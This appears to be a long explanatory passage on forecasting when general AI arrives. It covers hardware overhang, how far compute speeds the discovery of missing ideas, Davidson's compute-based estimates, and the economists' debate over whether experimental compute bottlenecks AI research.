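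Sandberg measured spare compute as the number of emulations that $1 million could pay for when the first one arrived. If hardware comes last, the number is between 0.001 and 1, because the first project, with a budget of $1 million to $1 billion, can only just afford one emulation. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, the number can be far larger. The densest cluster of runs had fewer than 1,000 emulations per $1 million, but the top quarter reached several billion and the top tenth reached 10^16. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take the most extreme results, which came from runs in which the brain turned out to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough came late.

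### Many copies at once

Spare compute matters because people can copy a program and run the copies on it. Shulman and Sandberg based an argument on this in 2010. They assumed that a machine's effective intelligence grows with its hardware, which can make it faster, make it more capable or run more copies of it. They also assumed that machines able to do AI research would improve AI, and would do so faster with more effective intelligence.

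If compute is the last requirement met, researchers build the first human-level system as soon as they can afford the hardware. That system uses nearly all the hardware they can get, so further growth has to wait for more. If software is the last requirement met, hardware has already improved beyond what a human-level system needs, so developers can immediately run many copies, or very fast ones. An optimist about software should therefore expect an early and fairly gradual transition, and a pessimist should expect a late and sudden one. Sandberg concluded in *Why early singularities are softer* that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition.

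Shulman had written down the core of this argument in 2008, in a reply to Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom*. Hanson expected developers to cut the cost of emulations by several orders of magnitude quite easily, and then to find further savings very hard. Shulman let s be the researcher-years spent so far on improving emulations, h the amount of hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

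ds/dt = h × e(s)

As s grows, each unit of hardware runs more researchers, and the gain is proportional to h. If e is proportional to s, for example, research grows exponentially, and ten times the hardware makes it double ten times as fast. Diminishing returns may cancel each improvement when there is little hardware, but with a great deal of hardware the same improvements lead to further ones.

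Taken literally, the equation gives absurd results. If research doubled every ten years with just enough hardware, five orders of magnitude to spare would cut the doubling time to less than an hour. Part of the problem, as Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, is that two research teams may do the same work, and repeating a discovery is worth almost nothing. Shulman and Sandberg themselves relied on a similar point. They suspected that AI software had been slow to come because insights have to follow one another, so 10,000 people working for a year probably can't replace 1,000 working for ten. If that is why the idea came late, copies of the AI will face the same difficulty afterwards. Running them faster would speed up their thinking, but they would still have to wait for experiments.

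The other half of the argument, that a compute-limited arrival leads to gradual growth, has weakened since 2010. It suits emulations, where running the brain model takes the most compute, but with today's AI, training does. Epoch AI notes that developers commonly train frontier models on tens of thousands of GPUs, the processors behind most modern AI, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. If a company needed all of its 30,000 GPUs to train general AI but only 30 to run each copy, it could run a thousand copies as soon as training ended. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes this objection in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* and adds that even a system that needed much of the world's computing power might discover algorithms efficient enough to run a thousand others.

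The ratio could be much larger. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that if AI systems matched expert AI researchers at running costs like today's, one developer's present compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming graphics card of the time could run a human-level system after a few years of work on the system's efficiency.

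A developer that had reached the limit of its own budget would still be using only part of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so taking over the rest would have given it seven to ten times as much. This reserve may shrink. If the top two labs have 20% of the total and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years.

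How gradual the growth would be depends on how quickly more hardware arrives. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example in which superintelligence needs 100 times the compute of general AI and compute grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year. If general AI already uses all the available compute, the hundredfold increase takes about 18 years. With a tenfold surplus it takes about nine, and with a hundredfold surplus compute causes no delay. But if compute grew fivefold a year, the recent rate for the largest training runs, even a developer with no surplus would need less than three years. A transition limited by compute could therefore still be very fast by most people's standards.

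The link between lateness and suddenness isn't general either. It holds in the running example because compute can take at most 20 years, so a longer delay must be due to the idea. In Sandberg's 2014 model the pattern mostly reverses. Runs limited by scanning or neuroscience tended to succeed earlier than runs limited by hardware, partly because research had to begin within 30 years and partly because in some runs computing power barely reached the required level, and did so very late. Someone who thinks a mind needs an enormous amount of computing, and that the price of computing will fall slowly, can coherently expect general AI to arrive late and gradually.

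### When the idea needs large experiments

Shulman and Sandberg's contrast works best if researchers can find the idea on small machines. Suppose instead that they can recognise it only in experiments that need as much compute as general AI. This is an extreme case of *gated discovery*, in which nobody can find the idea until compute has passed some level. The idea then always comes last, but it need not come much later. If researchers have a 50% chance per year of finding it once they can afford the experiments, the mean wait is two years. If affordable compute grows tenfold every four years, it will be about three times what general AI needs after that wait. The first system will still take about a third of the affordable hardware, which is close to the result if compute had been the last requirement.

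In this case, the requirement met last is a poor guide to what would bring general AI sooner. The idea always arrives last, but when it arrives depends on when enough compute becomes affordable. If chips had become cheap enough a year earlier, researchers could have started the experiments a year earlier and would, on average, have found the idea a year earlier too.

The result changes if smaller experiments are enough to find the idea. Suppose they need only 1% of the threshold compute, which is available eight years before the threshold itself is reached. With the same 50% hazard, researchers have about a 98% chance of finding the idea during those eight years, which would make compute the last requirement met.

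Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on how large experiments have to be as mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, but developers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) counts how many past innovations researchers could still have found under various caps on compute and concludes that caps alone would probably not slow progress dramatically.

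Experiments would also need some of the spare compute that could otherwise run copies. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, AI systems could not cause explosive acceleration through software alone if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. In that case, if the missing idea came late, developers could run millions of copies as researchers but would have too little compute to test most of their proposals.

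### What an observer would see

If hardware comes last, there should be plenty of warning. Sandberg expected researchers to emulate smaller animals first, while human brains were still too expensive to emulate. A project could also emulate a human brain earlier by running it slowly. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough may be sudden, and may come after society has decided that the field is making no progress and is not worth watching. If the discovery is equally likely in each year that it hasn't yet been made, a long wait is no sign that it is close.

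In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how to tell when general AI is within reach of a huge engineering effort like the Manhattan Project. They call such a period a runway. By then, researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and divided the remaining work into problems that money can help solve. Levin and Maas thought it most likely that AI was still approaching a runway, but allowed that it might already be on one, or that there might never be one. In that last case, AI keeps improving at about its usual rate, without anyone ever having a roadmap, until a single discovery in mathematics, neuroscience or computer science that costs almost nothing to implement promptly turns existing technology into general AI.

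They suggest looking for well-defined sub-problems, a measured relation between resources and results, and progress that depends more on capital than on rare talent. Other signs are multiple approaches that teams can pursue in parallel, quick feedback from experiments, and changes in how laboratories and governments behave. These signs should become stronger as compute and engineering become the main obstacles, but they would not reveal that a single discovery, made with few resources, was about to make a runway unnecessary. Steady improvement can't rule out such a discovery, because AI improves steadily in this scenario too.

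Levin and Maas admit that if there were going to be no runway, nobody could tell in advance. They think the absence of a runway is unlikely because all the most comparable projects, including the Apollo program, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider, needed large-scale engineering. This is weak evidence, since a list of famous engineering projects is unlikely to include a discovery that needed no engineering.

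In 2020 no AI lab had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, and Levin and Maas took this as a sign that the field had not reached the runway. They estimated that an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $80 billion a year and thought this effectively beyond the private sector. By 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, frontier AI companies were deploying more capital, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined. This suggests that investors believe compute and engineering are now the main limits. They could be mistaken, as the US defence research agency DARPA was when it spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993, long before the field was ready. If an idea is still missing, the data centres that companies are building will add to the spare compute available when someone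 finds it.

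## When more compute makes discovery faster

Those data centres may also lead to the discovery sooner, as Moravec expected faster machines to do. Most of the examples so far assumed a discovery hazard of 5% a year, however much compute researchers had.

The forecast depends on how compute helps. If compute limits the number of experiments researchers can run in a year, then their chance of finding the missing idea that year, if they haven't already, depends on how much compute they have. If they soon learn all they can at any one scale, the chance depends on how fast compute is growing. There may also be no chance of finding the idea until compute passes some level. These possibilities are hard to tell apart while compute is growing quickly, but they lead to very different forecasts if growth stops.

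### When the amount of compute matters

A simple rule for a hazard that rises with the amount of compute is

λ(t) = λ0 × (C(t)/C0)^β

Here λ0 is the discovery hazard today, C0 is today's compute, C(t) is the compute available in t years, and β measures how much compute helps. If β is 0, more compute doesn't help. If β is 1, doubling the compute doubles the hazard, which would be reasonable if every experiment had the same small chance of revealing the idea and only compute limited the number of experiments. Lower values allow for experiments that duplicate one another and for a shortage of people to think of new ones. Doubling the hazard takes four times as much compute at β = 0.5 and about a thousand times as much at β = 0.1.

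If compute grows at a continuous rate g, the hazard grows exponentially at the rate βg. This is Gompertz's law, which actuaries use for human death rates because an adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. Adding up the hazard over t years gives the chance that the idea is still missing:

S(t) = exp[−(λ0/(βg)) × (e^(βgt) − 1)]

Setting S(t) to one half and solving for t gives the median wait:

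median = ln(1 + βg × ln 2 / λ0) / (βg)

If compute grows fourfold a year, g is ln 4, or about 1.39. With a hazard of 5% today, the medians are as follows.

| β | Median wait if compute grows fourfold a year | Median wait if it grows 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 years | 14 years |
| 0.1 | 7.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 0.5 | 3.4 years | 7.2 years |
| 1 | 2.2 years | 5.2 years |

If compute grows fourfold a year, even a β of 0.1 cuts the median wait by almost half, because compute increases a thousandfold every five years and the hazard doubles over the same period.

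The rule also gives the hazard for earlier years. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,700 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. If the hazard was 5% a year with Grok 4's compute, then with GPT-3's compute it was 2.4% for β = 0.1 and 0.12% for β = 0.5. If compute helps a lot, the decades of failure before 2020 are therefore weak evidence about the hazard today, because researchers then had hardly any chance of success.

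General AI still can't arrive until there is enough compute. In the running example, where compute grows more slowly, at tenfold every four years, the median wait is about 17 years if compute doesn't help discovery. It falls to just under 15 years at β = 0.1 and to 10.4 at β = 0.5, barely more than the 10-year median for the compute alone. The idea arrives after the compute in 63% of cases if compute doesn't help, 53% at β = 0.1 and 28% at β = 0.5.

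### When only growth matters

Under that rule, a laboratory that ran experiments of the same size for a century would have the same chance of success in its last year as in its first. That is hard to believe if researchers try the most promising experiments first. The opposite extreme is that only larger experiments than anyone has run before can reveal anything new. The hazard then follows the percentage growth of compute:

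λ(t) = κ × C′(t)/C(t)

where C′(t) is the rate at which compute is increasing. If fourfold annual growth gives a hazard of 5%, κ is about 0.036. The hazard stays at 5% while that growth lasts, so the median wait is 14 years, exactly as if compute made no difference. Adding up the hazard gives

chance of having found the idea = 1 − (C/C0)^(−κ)

The formula does not include time, so a tenfold increase in compute brings an 8% chance of finding the idea whether the increase takes one year or fifty.

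Davidson used a rule of this kind in 2021 as an alternative to counting calendar years. Each trial was a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone had used to develop an AI system. He took the form of the rule from a standard economic model of research:

Ȧ = δ × Ċ × A^φ

A is the level of AI technology, C is the largest amount of compute used so far, a dot over a variable marks its rate of increase, and δ is a constant. Past progress makes further progress easier if φ is positive and harder if φ is negative. The economists' version uses the number of researchers instead of Ċ.

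As long as φ is less than 1, A eventually grows in proportion to C^(1/(1−φ)). Each 1% increase in compute then improves the technology by about the same percentage each time. Davidson assumed that every 1% improvement in the technology has the same unknown chance of producing general AI, because he was unsure by several orders of magnitude how much improvement it would take. So each 1% increase in compute has the same chance of success as any other, and the forecaster lowers the estimate of that chance after every failure, as in the calendar-year model.

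Davidson thought his calendar-year estimate of the chance of general AI suited a field whose research effort grew at a typical rate, which he took to be 4.3% a year. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, so AI was getting more research per year than a typical field. When he counted 1% increases in total researcher-years instead of calendar years, his estimate of the chance of general AI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%.

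Davidson then had to estimate X, the number of doublings of compute equivalent to one doubling of total researcher-years. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. Total researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period. A 44-fold cut is about five and a half halvings, so Davidson chose an X of about 5. He suspected the true figure might be higher, because this comparison leaves out other products of research, such as new network designs.

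The number of trials still to come depended on spending. GPT-3, then the largest run, had cost around $4.6 million. Davidson expected a dollar to buy 100 times as much compute by 2036, and considered a conservative case in which the largest run by then would cost $100 million and an aggressive one in which it would cost $100 billion. With his central first-year chance of 1/300, he got these chances of general AI by 2036:

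| Cost of the largest run by 2036 | X = 1 | X = 5 | X = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 13% | 7% | 4.4% |
| $100 billion | 22% | 13% | 8.1% |

The conservative case is long out of date. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg finds that the cost of the most expensive training run rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, to hundreds of millions of dollars. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that training costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, starting from Grok 4's cost, the most expensive run would reach $100 billion in about 2031, five years before Davidson's aggressive date.

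Compute has also grown faster than he allowed for. A tenfold increase in compute counts as about 231 of his trials, so the conservative case had about 770 trials between 2020 and 2036, and the aggressive case about 1,470. The growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 amounted to about 750 trials in five years, and none produced general AI. At his central settings, this should lower the estimated chance per trial by only about 7%, because about 4,100 trials had already failed by 2020.

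Davidson would have preferred to count all the compute used in AI research, but chose the largest training run because it was easier to measure. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. If that share stays constant, both measures grow by the same percentage and a forecaster can use either. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) says developers might keep their largest runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their compute. Davidson's measure would then keep counting new trials at the same rate, even though a smaller share of compute was left for experiments, which is where researchers would presumably find a missing idea.

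### When discovery has to wait for compute

In gated discovery, the search can't start until compute passes the gate, so its length W comes on top of the wait for compute:

T = T_compute + W

In the running example, if the gate is at the compute threshold, the average wait for general AI is 30 years, with 10 for the compute and then 20 for the idea. In the later-of-two model, the waits overlap, so the average is about 23 years.

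| Years from now | General AI, independent waits | General AI, gated discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 3% |
| 10 | 20% | 11% |
| 15 | 40% | 22% |
| 20 | 63% | 37% |
| 30 | 78% | 62% |

The median rises from about 17 years to about 25. If researchers can find the idea with a tenth of the threshold compute, discovery becomes possible up to four years before compute reaches the threshold, and the average wait is about 27 years.

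The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, may be a case where more compute made discovery faster. It was introduced in 2017. In the essay *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting, warns that the next fundamental idea might take a long time to find. In the comments, he remarks that transformers in some sense took more than 60 years to invent. A commenter replied that transformers weren't useful until there was enough compute, since even a minimal one has tens of millions of adjustable numbers, and compared Nesov's remark to complaining that nobody had written Minecraft in the 1950s. If the commenter is right, most of those 60 years don't show how long researchers need once they have the hardware to try an idea.

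Davidson made the same allowance by using a later start date, which excludes failures from years when nobody could have succeeded. One of his alternatives to 1956 was 2000. Around then, $1 billion could first buy a machine that did 10^15 FLOP per second, his colleague Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate for matching the brain. When each calendar year counts as one trial, starting in 2000 cuts the number of failures by 2020 from 64 to 20, but raises the chance of general AI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%.

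A late start matters more when trials are defined by compute. Davidson assumed that the first general AI would need at least as much computing power as a brain, and that its developers would have to run it for at least two weeks to find the bugs. That takes 10^21 FLOP. GPT-3 had used about 300 times as much, so enough compute had become available not long before 2020, and only about 570 of the 4,100 earlier trials still counted as failures.

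His central estimate of 15% for 2036 was the average of four models, each of which weighted the two spending cases equally. Two of the models started in 1956. The one with the exchange rate gave 11%. The other gave 12% and was based on an even chance that general AI would arrive by the time a run used 10^24 FLOP, about as much computation as a brain does in its first 30 years.

The remaining two models started at 10^21 FLOP. One, the evolution model, gave an even chance of general AI by 10^41 FLOP, an estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems over evolution. The other gave each order of magnitude between 10^21 and 10^41 the same chance, with a 20% chance that general AI would need more. The resulting probabilities were about 18% and 22%. The evolution model gave a higher chance than the childhood model, even though its halfway point was 17 orders of magnitude higher, because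 its late start excluded most of the discouraging evidence.

Much of the gap between Davidson's 15% and the 4% he got using calendar years thus comes from gates that he thought had already opened. Such gates make general AI look closer, because failures before they opened count less as evidence against it arriving soon. The gate in the running example is still in the future, so it delays general AI instead. Davidson's overall estimate for 2036 was 8%, which combined calendar years, researcher-years and compute and allowed for the possibility that general AI is impossible.

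### If compute stops growing

Suppose compute grows fourfold a year for five years and then stops growing. If the hazard depends on the amount of compute, with β = 0.1, it doubles from 5% to 10% a year over that time and stays there, so someone will almost certainly find the idea eventually. If the hazard depends on how fast compute is growing, it is 5% a year for the first five years and zero afterward, so the chance of ever finding the idea is 22%.

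Under gated discovery, the wait for the idea depends on whether compute passed the gate before growth slowed. If the gate is equally likely to lie anywhere within the next five orders of magnitude of compute, five years of fourfold annual growth gives a 60% chance of passing it. The hazard of discovery stays at 5% if compute has passed the gate and is zero otherwise. The table gives the median wait in each case. The middle row shows a milder slowdown, in which compute grows roughly as fast as better chips alone would allow if spending stayed flat.

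| Compute growth after year 5 | Hazard follows the amount of compute | Hazard follows growth | Gated discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year, as before | 7.7 years | 14 years | 18 years |
| 1.4-fold a year | 8.2 years | 42 years | 21 years |
| None | 8.3 years | No median (22% chance of ever finding it) | 38 years (60% chance of ever finding it) |

These waiting times are for the idea alone. Suppose the compute threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next five orders of magnitude. If compute stops growing after five years, there is a 40% chance that it never reaches the threshold, whatever researchers discover.

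The sudden drop to zero is partly an artefact of counting only the largest run. If C is instead all the compute researchers have ever used, which is closer to what Davidson wanted, it keeps growing after the stop, though by a smaller percentage each year. After t years the hazard is 5% / (1 + 1.39t), so it halves in about nine months and falls to 0.6% after five years. If researchers hadn't found the idea by the time growth stopped, they would have about an 11% chance of finding it in another 20 years at constant compute. If the hazard stayed at 10%, the chance would be 86%.

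In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), more compute for experiments makes algorithms improve faster. But ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, so researchers need ever more compute to keep algorithms improving at the same percentage rate. In the long run, the growth of AI capabilities therefore depends on how fast compute grows rather than how much there is, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of capabilities.

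They applied this to the time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI agents can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. OpenAI's spending plans implied slower growth in compute from about 2028. With that slowdown, agents that could do month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and agents that could do them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggested. The time horizon has since doubled faster than every seven months, the rate they started from, so the dates are probably too late. The model also assumes that compute, not labour, limits research, so adding more AI researchers would not speed it up.

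Whitfill and colleagues describe a long series of improvements, each harder than the last. A single missing idea doesn't become harder to find because researchers are looking for it, which is a reason to expect the amount of compute to matter even after it stops growing. But researchers' failed attempts suggest that the idea was hard to find all along, and they will already have tried the easy experiments. The truth is probably between the two rules. A commenter on Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) guessed, with low confidence, that after a freeze on both compute and hiring, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, partly because companies would learn to make better use of what they had.

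### When growth might slow

Epoch AI finds that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, and that the evidence for further slowing is not statistically significant. If the hazard follows the growth rate of these additions, the slowdown has already cut the hazard by about half, but if it follows the amount of compute, the hazard has risen throughout.

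The leading developers are growing faster than the industry as a whole. The most recent figures in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* show Anthropic's spending on compute rising fourfold a year, to almost $40 billion annualised, and OpenAI's rising threefold. Construction should also keep growth high in 2027. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centres well under construction and due that year.

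Several financial forecasters expect growth in AI spending to slow or reverse in 2028. Wen (2026), in *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近*, a Chinese survey of their projections, reports that JPMorgan expects AI capital spending to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then almost stop growing by early 2028. Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies' spending to grow 12% in 2028, and an economist at Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall by about 10%. Epoch AI's more optimistic *AI in 2030* argues that compute could keep growing exponentially until 2030, and lists a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and a shortage of chips or energy among the things most likely to interrupt that growth.

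If spending stayed flat, compute would still grow, but more slowly, and falling chip prices would soften the slowdown. According to *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI chips in 2029 by 41%, to $796 billion, mainly because it expected chips to be cheaper. Lower expected demand played a much smaller part.

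Nesov estimated that the compute of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, and that this would fall to 1.4-fold once budgets stopped rising. Compute would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028 at the faster rate, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years at the slower rate. A commenter who allowed for growing chip production put the slower rate at 1.56-fold. If the yearly chance of finding the missing idea rises and falls with compute growth, a 5% chance would drop to 1.2% when growth slows to 1.4-fold.

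Longer construction times could slow the growth of compute even if investors remain willing to fund it. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Developers could once rent chips within days, but now they must build data centres and power plants, and they may eventually need new chip factories, which take four or five years to build. If the trend at the time had continued, a trillion-dollar cluster would have arrived around 2030, but these delays would push it back to about 2035. Investors could shorten the delays by committing money sooner, but few will do so before seeing the returns on the previous round.

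In his later essay, Nesov expects compute growth to slow a second time, and more sharply, from about 2032, when developers will be retiring old chips almost as fast as they install new ones. He still thinks someone could find a fundamentally new idea at any time and that the compute already in place would be enough to exploit it. One of his commenters believes that more than 90% of algorithmic progress follows from the growth of compute. If so, the search for such an idea would also slow down.

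## Evidence on how far compute helps researchers find ideas

The commenter's 90% is a guess. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers tried to measure how much algorithmic progress depends on compute, and their estimates range from almost not at all to completely. The degree of dependence matters more than it used to because AI systems are lowering the cost of research labour much faster than chip makers are lowering the cost of compute. If labour can substitute for experiments, the missing idea may come soon even if data centres stop growing. If it can't, a huge staff of AI researchers would spend most of its time waiting for results.

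### Research with two inputs

In 1998 Hanson told Moravec that his model needed a production function. Economists now write one for AI research with two inputs: labour L, meaning the thinking that people or AI systems do, and experimental compute K. The output Y is the pace at which algorithms improve. Many of them use the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

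The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1, a lab that loses some of its compute can make up for it by hiring. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), the Cobb–Douglas form. If compute is fixed, each extra unit of labour then adds less than the last, but output can still grow without limit. When ρ is below zero, adding labour raises output only up to a limit.

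Suppose ρ = −0.5 and α = 0.5, and both inputs are measured in units of what a lab has today, so that K, L and Y all start at 1. If the lab gets 100 times as much labour but no more compute, L^(−0.5) falls to 0.1, and Y = (0.5 + 0.05)^(−2), or about 3.3. With a million times the labour, Y is 3.99. With unlimited labour, the second term vanishes and Y = 0.5^(−2) = 4. Adding researchers without more compute could therefore make progress at most four times as fast as it is now. This limit is proportional to K, so doubling compute would raise it to eight times.

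The table gives the pace of research for several values of ρ, with compute fixed and today's pace equal to 1.

| Labour | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 3.8 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 | 32 | No limit |

In the top row, where labour is only ten times today's, the columns are close together, so we can learn little about where the ceiling is from a modest increase in labour.

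When the substitution parameter is below zero, abundant labour also makes compute more important. At the start of the worked example, 1% more compute speeds up research by 0.5%, but with 100 times the labour, it does so by 0.9%. The exponent β, which linked compute to the discovery hazard in the earlier formula, would therefore rise toward 1 as the number of AI researchers grew.

### The dispute over bottlenecks

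The debate about ρ began with a scenario called a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and make algorithms more efficient, so that more of these systems can run on the same chips and research speeds up again. Epoch AI objected that compute for experiments would soon limit this process. It had no estimate of ρ for AI research, so it used one from American manufacturing, about −0.4 for labour and capital. With α at 0.5, that caps research at about six times today's pace.

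Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that economists usually estimate ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while the argument applies it to changes of many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Over longer periods the estimates are closer to zero, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around whichever input has become plentiful. These are all good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but only the last two are reasons to think the true value is higher.

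Davidson also argued that K isn't really fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs matter, and those grow along with the runs. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that supply could support has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is better evidence than anything from manufacturing because it concerns AI. But the number of researchers also grew rapidly in those years, which could have hidden the effect of fewer experiments.

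Davidson thought a ceiling below ten was implausible, because an unlimited number of researchers could run smaller experiments, stop hopeless ones early and think of better ones. His best guess for ρ was between −0.2 and 0. Even so, he gave only a 10–40% chance that algorithms would become 100,000 times as efficient within a year on fixed hardware.

Four months later, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the parameter using data on AI companies. Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee.

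Companies did buy more compute, and the simplest version of the model gives a ρ of about 0.6, which means labour can readily replace compute. But they may have bought it partly because larger models need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu counted frontier-sized experiments instead of raw compute, they found that labour could hardly replace experiments, so in that version extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

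We can't tell from the data which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company spent a third as much compute on research as on training each year, because their only evidence for the ratio was one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, so the second estimate comes from data in which one of the two inputs never changes. They warn that it could be badly wrong.

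*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the existing findings inconclusive and proposes that labs give their teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Since this would be expensive, it also suggests using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill also call for experiments because they think the existing data are less reliable than most people realise.

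### Why growth rates can't separate the causes

Another approach starts from overall trends. By one rough estimate from early 2025, better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given level of frontier performance by a factor of three to four each year. Research hardware was growing about fourfold a year. The quality-adjusted workforce was doubling each year, but useful labour grew only about 1.6-fold because people in a larger workforce duplicate more of one another's work.

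We can't tell from these figures how much of the progress came from compute and how much from labour. Suppose that algorithms improve by 4^a × 1.6^b a year, where a and b measure the contributions of compute and labour. Setting this equal to 3.5 gives one equation with two unknowns, and very different pairs of values satisfy it.

| Explanation | a | b | Yearly improvement if compute stops growing |
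|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 0.9 | 0 | None |
| A mixture | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5-fold |
| All labour | 0 | 2.7 | 3.5-fold |

All the rows fit the record equally well, because compute and labour grew together throughout. Only a period in which one grew without the other could show which row is right. The mixture in the middle row is based on a guess, informed by a few poll questions, that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly. If the slowdown were threefold instead, the yearly improvement without compute growth would be 1.4-fold.

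### What past ideas cost to find

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined the compute used to develop 36 techniques behind two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. All the techniques concern pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. For each one, Barnett added up the compute for the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it and noted the total speed of the hardware.

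Nine of the 36 ideas needed almost no computation. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so their inventors could check that the results matched without training a model. About half of the 36 would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with no more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 chips.

For the techniques that did need substantial computation, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold. Researchers were therefore spending more on each idea. They may not have needed to, since people with more chips tend to run larger experiments. Barnett also counted only the experiments reported in the papers, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work showing that the techniques still helped at larger scales.

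Counting every technique equally may also hide the importance of compute. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and validate. Researchers could still find half of all improvements with little compute if those are mostly the less valuable ones.

### Three ideas on older hardware

Barnett's figures allow a rough test of whether researchers could have found particular ideas ten years before they did. If the compute a dollar buys grew 1.3-fold a year, a given budget would have bought about one-fourteenth as much compute ten years earlier. If the price of computing instead halved every 18 months, as Bostrom's slower case assumed, the same budget would have bought about one-hundredth as much.

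The transformer, from 2017, is the best candidate for a fundamental idea on the list. Its inventors' experiments took 4×10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs, or five and a half days at the machine's full rated speed. In 2007, a machine of the same price would have needed between eleven weeks and a year and a half. A patient and well-funded group could have run the experiments, so a lack of compute probably didn't prevent anyone from finding the transformer then. In 1987, even assuming the slower rate of hardware improvement, a machine of that price would have needed about 40 years, which supports the commenter who thought researchers had to wait for better hardware to find the idea.

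Recognising the transformer's importance would have been harder in 2007. The original experiments were on translation, so a group that ran them then would have had only a better translation program. Much of the evidence that transformers could do far more came from models like GPT-3, which took almost 8,000 times as much compute as those experiments. GPT-3's training run cost $4.6 million in 2020. In 2010 it would have cost between $60 million and $500 million, and nobody would have spent that much based on a better translation program.

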